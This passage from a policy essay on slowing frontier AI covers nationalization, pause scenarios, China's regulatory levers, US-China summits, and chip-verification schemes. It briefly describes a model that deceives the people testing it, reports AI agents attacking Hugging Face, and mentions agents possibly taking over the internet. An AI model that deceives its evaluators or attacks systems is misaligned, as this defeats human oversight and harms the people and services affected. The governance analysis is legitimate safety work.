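Bostrom would keep AGI development in private companies and invite investors from all over the world, including governments that compete with the United States. The American government would promise not to seize the companies. It could still regulate them and stop work on more advanced models until they met safety standards.

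Bostrom hopes that countries with shares in American AI would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. The plan could work with one company or several, and he doesn't choose between them. A single company would have more room to pause, while several would spread power more widely. Because new regulations take a long time to write, Bostrom suggests that officials might have to work inside the companies or meet their leaders regularly.

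Wide ownership could make a halt harder, though. Bostrom wants political and business leaders to own shares so that they will defend the companies against confiscation, but they would also lose money if the government stopped the work. Clinch River lasted for years partly because members of Congress had projects of their own to protect, and an AI company with shareholders in every capital could have even more defenders.

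### The argument over nationalization in 2026

The journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026). Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and does not trust the few rich men who control it. Ackerman's evidence includes an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10% and still works at the company.

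Some readers thought Ackerman wanted to bail the companies out. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) replied that the owners should get nothing and that the government could take over the companies under the Defense Production Act. Courts might well disagree, since the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property.

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours free markets, argues against both full nationalization and milder forms such as government shareholdings. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies, and administration officials had reportedly discussed taking stakes in them. Thierer thinks officials would choose which companies and technical ideas succeed, which would weaken competition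 and innovation. He would rather deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and general regulation.

Neither argument shows whether a government would pause. Ackerman is right that private owners profit from continuing, but a government owner can too. If it owned half of the companies, it would lose half of their profits by ordering a long halt. Thierer's point about innovation could be a reason to nationalize if the aim were to slow AI down. But a slow, bureaucratic project might remain just as dangerous while losing the lead that would let it pause.

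### Six months ahead with a deceptive model

Suppose an American developer is six months ahead of China when its tests show that a new model deceives the people checking it. The developer needs four months to find out why and fix the problem.

If a single project were run as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, its testers could stop training at once. The audit and risk teams, the board and a senior official would hear about it within hours, but the public and most of Congress might not. The board could keep the work stopped for four months, which would reduce the lead over China to two months if Chinese developers continued at the same speed.

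Now suppose five American companies are competing, and the other four are one, two, three and five months behind the leader. The leader's testers tell their managers, and any outside evaluators with access find out too. The company might not tell the state of California, because SB 53 doesn't require it to report deception that appears only in a test designed to provoke it. The chief executive can stop work only at that company. After a month the second company reaches the same level, and it may not know about the problem.

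| Length of pause | One project: position against China | Five companies: rivals that overtake the leader | Five companies: delay to the most advanced American AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5.5 months ahead | None | 14 days |
| 4 months | 2 months ahead | Three | 1 month |
| 9 months | 3 months behind | All four | 1 month |

A single project can therefore pause for as long as the country's lead lasts, whereas the leading company can pause only for the month it is ahead of its nearest rival. If the company stops for longer, it loses customers and investors while the others continue. The five companies could match the project's four-month pause only if they all stopped at the leader's level, which would require an agreement or a law.

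Five companies would have a better chance of finding the deception. If each testing team had a 70% chance of noticing it, a single team would miss it 30% of the time, while five independent teams with similar models would all miss it only 0.2% of the time. In practice the teams would share some blind spots, and a discovery helps other companies only if they hear about it. A government project could get part of this benefit by setting up a second independent team, which would reduce the chance of missing the deception from 30% to 9%.

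Who decides whether to pause may matter more than any of these numbers. The company's chief executive would have to accept being overtaken within weeks. The president would have more time, but would have to give up most of the country's lead over a problem the public could not see, in a project meant to stay ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends telling China about the pause, showing it evidence of the danger and opening talks on a treaty. That would be especially hard for a secret project, which would have to reveal how far it had got and that it had stopped.

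## Would China slow down AI, alone or with the United States?

The Chinese government could probably order its AI companies to slow down faster than the American government could, because neither the courts nor the legislature would block the order. So far it has shown little wish to do so. In September 2026 it dismissed American calls for a slowdown as fear-mongering, although President Xi Jinping says AI must stay under human control. A joint slowdown would also require each country to check the other's data centres, and methods for doing this are still at an early stage.

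### Private companies and public money

China's best AI models come mostly from competing private companies. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are large internet companies, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are start-ups, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. These companies choose their own research projects and undercut one another's prices. Several let anyone download their models for free, and no one could recall those copies in a halt.

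The state sets goals for the AI industry and helps fund it. In 2017 it published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025 the cabinet added targets for using AI throughout the economy, including more than 70% adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027. A national fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) invests in AI companies.

Local governments have their own targets. They offer companies cheap computing power, office space and investment, and in March 2025 state-backed investors from three cities put money into Zhipu, the start-up now called Z.ai. Many cities also built data centres that had few customers. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. Even with Xi's authority, the central government has trouble holding back officials who expect to be promoted for building things.

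Chinese leaders also talk of a "whole-nation system", in which the state concentrates money and people on one goal, as it did to build an atomic bomb in the 1960s. Xi called for this approach to AI in April 2025. China's effort to make advanced chips fits this description more closely than its AI companies do. The third round of the state's main chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan, more than five times as much as the AI fund.

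Frontier AI research in China is therefore mostly market-driven, with strong state support. Only the chip effort comes close to a centrally mobilized program. The armed forces may have projects that outsiders cannot see, but halting frontier research in China would still mean stopping many competing companies, as it would in the United States.

### How officials could stop the work

China requires a licence that officials could refuse, and the American government has no equivalent. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The internet regulator had registered 346 services by March 2025. The assessments deal largely with political content, and the rules exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. A company can therefore still use an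 unreleased model in its own research, the same gap as in Senator Schiff's bill.

Chips and electricity give the state more control over research. In September 2025 regulators reportedly told the biggest technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The regulators wanted to help Chinese chip makers, but they could use the same power to limit AI training. Large data centres also need land, electricity and official approval, and state companies own the power grid.

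The Communist Party has influence inside the companies too. Any company with at least three party members is supposed to have a party branch. State investors have also taken 1% stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, and the ByteDance stake came with a seat on the subsidiary's board. Officials can summon executives or stop them from travelling. But a board member appointed to oversee news and video may know little about training a model, and party branches often do little. Officials could use these channels to order a halt more reliably than to learn that one was needed.

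### The campaign of 2020 and 2021

On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ten days later the authorities halted the initial public offering of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled. The offering would have raised at least $34 billion, the most ever. Over the next year officials acted against one part of the technology industry after another.

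| Target | What officials did | How fast | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Group | Stopped its share sale | 10 days after Ma's speech | Ant reorganised, and paid a fine of about $1 billion in 2023 |
| Didi, a ride-hailing company | Barred it from adding users, then removed its app from stores | 2 days after it sold shares in New York | It paid a $1.2 billion fine and could add users again in January 2023 |
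| Tutoring companies | Banned profit from teaching core school subjects | A single order in July 2021 | Mass layoffs, and some tutoring continued in secret at higher prices |
| Video games | Approved no new games, and limited children to three hours a week | Approvals stopped after July 2021 | Approvals resumed in April 2022 |

China's tutoring order destroyed most of the value of several large companies in days, without a vote or a trial. No American official could have acted so quickly. But parents kept buying tutoring in forms that were harder for officials to see. Thousands of chips are harder to hide than a tutor, but a ban on training large models might still push some of the work into hiding.

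The campaign had several motives, including financial risk, data security and the party's wish to control powerful businessmen. It targeted services that officials could watch from outside, and it did not stop the companies' AI research. It also cost Chinese technology companies more than $1 trillion in market value. By the spring of 2022, with the economy slowing, officials were promising to end the campaign. In February 2025 Xi held a televised meeting with business leaders that included Ma and the founder of DeepSeek.

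That experience may make officials slower to act against AI companies, which they now count on for growth. The campaign is good evidence that the Chinese state can carry out an order to stop, but much weaker evidence about whether a warning from engineers would prompt one. The government acted on nuclear power within days of Fukushima, but it had not acted on its own regulator's earlier warning.

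### Beijing's reply to the slowdown calls

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September 2026. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Guo called for open development that benefits everyone and did not offer to slow China's AI development.

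Chinese commentators stated the suspicion more bluntly in Global Times, a party newspaper. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted experts who thought that the American companies and the Trump administration both wanted to hold China back. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said the companies wanted a slowdown because Chinese models were improving fast. He predicted that no company would slow down and that each would "want others to slow down while they keep running".

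The suspicion has some basis. In his essay, Amodei also called for tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against Chinese laboratories that allegedly train their models on the outputs of American ones. Four months earlier, Anthropic had written in *2028* (2026) that it was essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. An official in Beijing could reasonably read the essay as a plan to preserve the American lead.

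But containment does not explain Anthropic's training delay or its 14-day wait, since neither holds back any Chinese company. A proposal can serve its proposer's interests and still describe a real danger. The 1958 halt to nuclear tests, for example, suited the side that was ahead, but the fallout from testing was still harmful.

Scott Singer, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, attributes Beijing's rejection mainly to geopolitics. He thinks its position may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). That is plausible, but it means waiting for a warning from a company that may prefer not to give one. Beijing was also responding to an American businessman whose government opposed a slowdown. Nobody yet knows how it would respond to an American president who offered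 to stop if China did.

### Warnings from inside China

Chinese leaders have talked about the dangers of AI for some time. In January 2025 the vice-premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car on a motorway, whose driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. In April, at the session where he called for a whole-nation effort, Xi warned of unprecedented risks and asked for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. A government-backed safety framework published that September lists loss of human control among the risks.

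Several of China's most senior computer scientists have gone further. In March 2024, Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, met Western researchers in Beijing and agreed with them on a set of red lines. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This is close to the limit on full recursive self-improvement that Amodei proposed more than two years later. Zhipu also signed the Seoul pledge of May 2024, alongside the American companies.

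These statements are easy to make, and "human control" can mean several things. Safety researchers mean that an AI does not resist correction, while party officials may also mean that companies and their chatbots obey the party. The desire for political control could still lead to a slowdown, since a government that fears losing it has a strong reason to dislike a technology that nobody can control. But the adoption targets for 2027 discourage a slowdown, because local officials are more likely to lose a promotion for missing a target than for not reading a safety report.

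### From Washington to Shenzhen

Xi visited the White House on 24 September. That morning Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) interpreted the post as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. Xi said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he also urged the two countries to draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", an apparent reference to American export controls.

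The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, had hoped for more from the summit. Two weeks earlier, its paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss pacing in their talks and to agree on how to define urgent safety concerns.

The governments instead set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The dialogue is due to meet next by November. CBS News (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that both governments had confirmed the channel. But Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other.

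An incident channel could still be useful. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If a Chinese company had been attacked in a similar way, it might have blamed the American government, and a call could prevent that mistake. A call could also get a warning about a dangerous model to the people with the authority to act on it. But the channel gives neither government a reason to slow down, and either can decide not to call.

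Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time in 2026, and came away with different accounts.

| Account of the Shenzhen meeting | What it reports about AI |
|---|---|
| Trump, according to news reports | "Minimum guardrails", and a discussion of superintelligence without a definition |
| Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary | Both leaders agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision made with AI |
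| Chinese state media | Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to stay under human control |

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports the guardrails. The next day, Bessent described the military agreement as one of the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese report, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the agreement. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work.

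The two leaders may well have agreed on the principle, since Xi and President Biden made a narrower agreement about nuclear weapons in November 2024. But if only one side has described a promise, the other can later deny making it. The promise also wouldn't slow research, because a country can keep humans in charge of its missiles while training AI as fast as it likes.

In Shenzhen, the American president was again the one who resisted limits. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days before the meeting, his Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

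### Counting chips

If the two governments agreed to slow down, each would need to know how much computing power the other had and how the other was using it. Very few factories can make the best AI chips, so inspectors could compare the factories' total output with the chips they found in data centres. They could look for undeclared sites with satellite images and records of electricity use. About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised the AI Futures Project's plan for the Effective Altruism Forum.

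The remaining chips could still matter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning new training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and allowing groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, only at monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The table shows how long a hidden group of chips would need for a forbidden run, assuming each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

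| Hidden chips (H100 equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years |
| 30,000 | 9 hours | 39 days |

The limit of 16 chips is therefore about right for a ban on training above 10²⁴ operations, since a group with 16 chips would take two years to break it. The inspectors' accuracy is the harder problem. The AI Futures Project's plan would track 98.5% of chips, according to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). In a country with two million chips, 30,000 would go untracked, and a group that controlled all of them could train a model with 10²⁶ operations in under six weeks.

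How much this matters depends on what the monitored companies are allowed to do. If they keep developing AI at a controlled speed, they have about 66 times as many chips as the hidden project, so it would struggle to catch up. Rodriguez and Cox make this argument about smuggled chips. If everyone else has stopped, the hidden project can take as long as it needs. A complete halt therefore requires much more accurate chip counting than a slowdown, contrary to the view that both need much the same monitoring.

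### Looking inside a data centre

After finding the chips, inspectors must still work out whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Yonadav Shavit (2023) described one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was working on. Inspectors would pick some chips at random and ask the owner for records showing how the fingerprinted models were trained. They would then repeat a small part of the training to check whether the records were genuine.

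If a country declared many chips and 1% of them were secretly training a forbidden model, a random inspection of 300 would catch at least one of the offending chips about 95% of the time. But this works only if nobody can tamper with the chips, and today's chips were not built to resist tampering. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring.

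Neither government would welcome inspections of its data centres, which hold business secrets and sometimes military ones. A training run is more like an underground nuclear test than an atmospheric one, because it releases nothing that a rival can detect from abroad. Khrushchev resisted inspections partly because he feared they would expose Soviet weakness, and China may have a similar fear about its chips.

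The equipment would be fairly cheap. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would then add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that government and industry jointly build one fully verifiable data centre to test the methods. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring foreign computing power without the other side's help. The American government would have reason to do both even if it doubted that an agreement was possible.

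### Better algorithms leave no trace

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that in early 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in known AI supercomputers and China had about 15%. The real gap is uncertain because the data covered only a fraction of all AI supercomputers and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese chip makers were probably many years behind.

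The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models is much smaller. Qi cites the 2026 AI Index, an annual report from Stanford, which put it at 2.7%. That figure probably understates the American lead, because it compares released models and American companies have stronger unreleased ones. Still, Chinese companies have come close to the frontier with perhaps a fifth of the computing power, partly by using better algorithms, which chip inspectors would not see.

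If algorithms keep becoming six times as efficient every year, a country with a fifth of its rival's chips is only about 11 months behind. At the same rate, a hidden project with 1.5% of the chips could match today's largest training runs in a little over two years. It would probably take longer, since people working in secret cannot easily share ideas or run large experiments.

To address this, Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research on algorithms that advances AI towards superintelligence, and enforce the ban through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means. This is the weakest part of their plan. A better training method may fit in a few pages, and a scientist can disguise work on it as permitted research, as Soviet weapons researchers did at Biopreparat. As AI does more of the research, fewer people will know about a secret project and be able to report it.

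Embedded evaluators might notice such work, but China would probably treat a foreigner with an employee's access to DeepSeek as a spy, and the United States would treat a Chinese evaluator at OpenAI the same way. Each country could use its own evaluators and share their findings, but each would have to trust people the other government could punish. A mixed team from countries that both sides accept might be easier to agree on, though it would still see both countries' secrets.

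### Three plans for a joint slowdown

The three best-known proposals differ in how much they would stop. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes Plan A, a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that could last for decades. Amodei made global coordination the third step of his September plan, but his summary of that step is a single sentence.

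| | Plan A | Scher and colleagues' draft | Amodei's third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The speed of development, with a pause in the mid-2030s at models that match human geniuses | New training above 10²⁴ operations, large unmonitored groups of chips, and research towards superintelligence | No figure in the summary |
| Who inspects | Each country regulates its own companies, and all can check the others | An international technical body, with American and Chinese intelligence agencies checking independently | Democratic and authoritarian governments would have to agree on this |
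| What happens after a breach | Others should detect it, and a secret project should be too small to keep pace | Sanctions and visa bans, then disruption of the work "if needed" | No penalty in the summary |

Scher and colleagues' limit is so low that the treaty would forbid anyone to train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models. The low limit leaves some margin in case better algorithms make models more capable with the same amount of computation.

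The proposed treaty would have an executive council whose first members were the United States and China, the two countries most able to break it. A council of two could hardly punish one of its own members, so each country would have to rely on its own response, as Kennedy did when the Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests in 1961. Disrupting a smaller country's work might mean cutting off its chips or sabotaging a data centre, but doing the same to a nuclear power could start a war. The treaty would therefore protect each country mainly by giving it early warning of a violation, and so time to resume its own work.

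Countries other than China could also undermine a pause, but they would probably take longer to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next competitor would need perhaps two years if both countries paused.

### Who would keep the lead?

Even with perfect inspections, the two governments would have to agree on which of them would end up ahead. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A avoids this question by giving China most of what it would want. Chinese companies would get access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would probably refuse. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

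The form of the limit affects which country gains. Beijing has reason to prefer a fixed ceiling on training, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, because China has fewer chips and a ceiling makes extra chips much less useful. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up the American lead. Washington has reason to prefer a rule that makes every company wait 90 days between models, because that would not change which country leads.

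Friedman's objection is strong as long as both governments think the main danger is losing the race. It weakens if they come to fear the technology more than each other, because a lead is worth little to a country that cannot control what it builds. The 1963 test ban was easier to accept because both sides could still test underground. AI has no obvious equivalent to underground testing, though a ban on AI systems that build their successors without human involvement would still let each country compete at almost everything else.

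The verification technology in Plan A would also take one to two years to develop. If work had begun in December 2026, the technology would be ready between December 2027 and December 2028, after the period in which Amodei expects a swarm of AI agents to be able to take over the internet. Until it was ready, any joint slowdown would have to rely on intelligence agencies and on promises that neither side could fully check.
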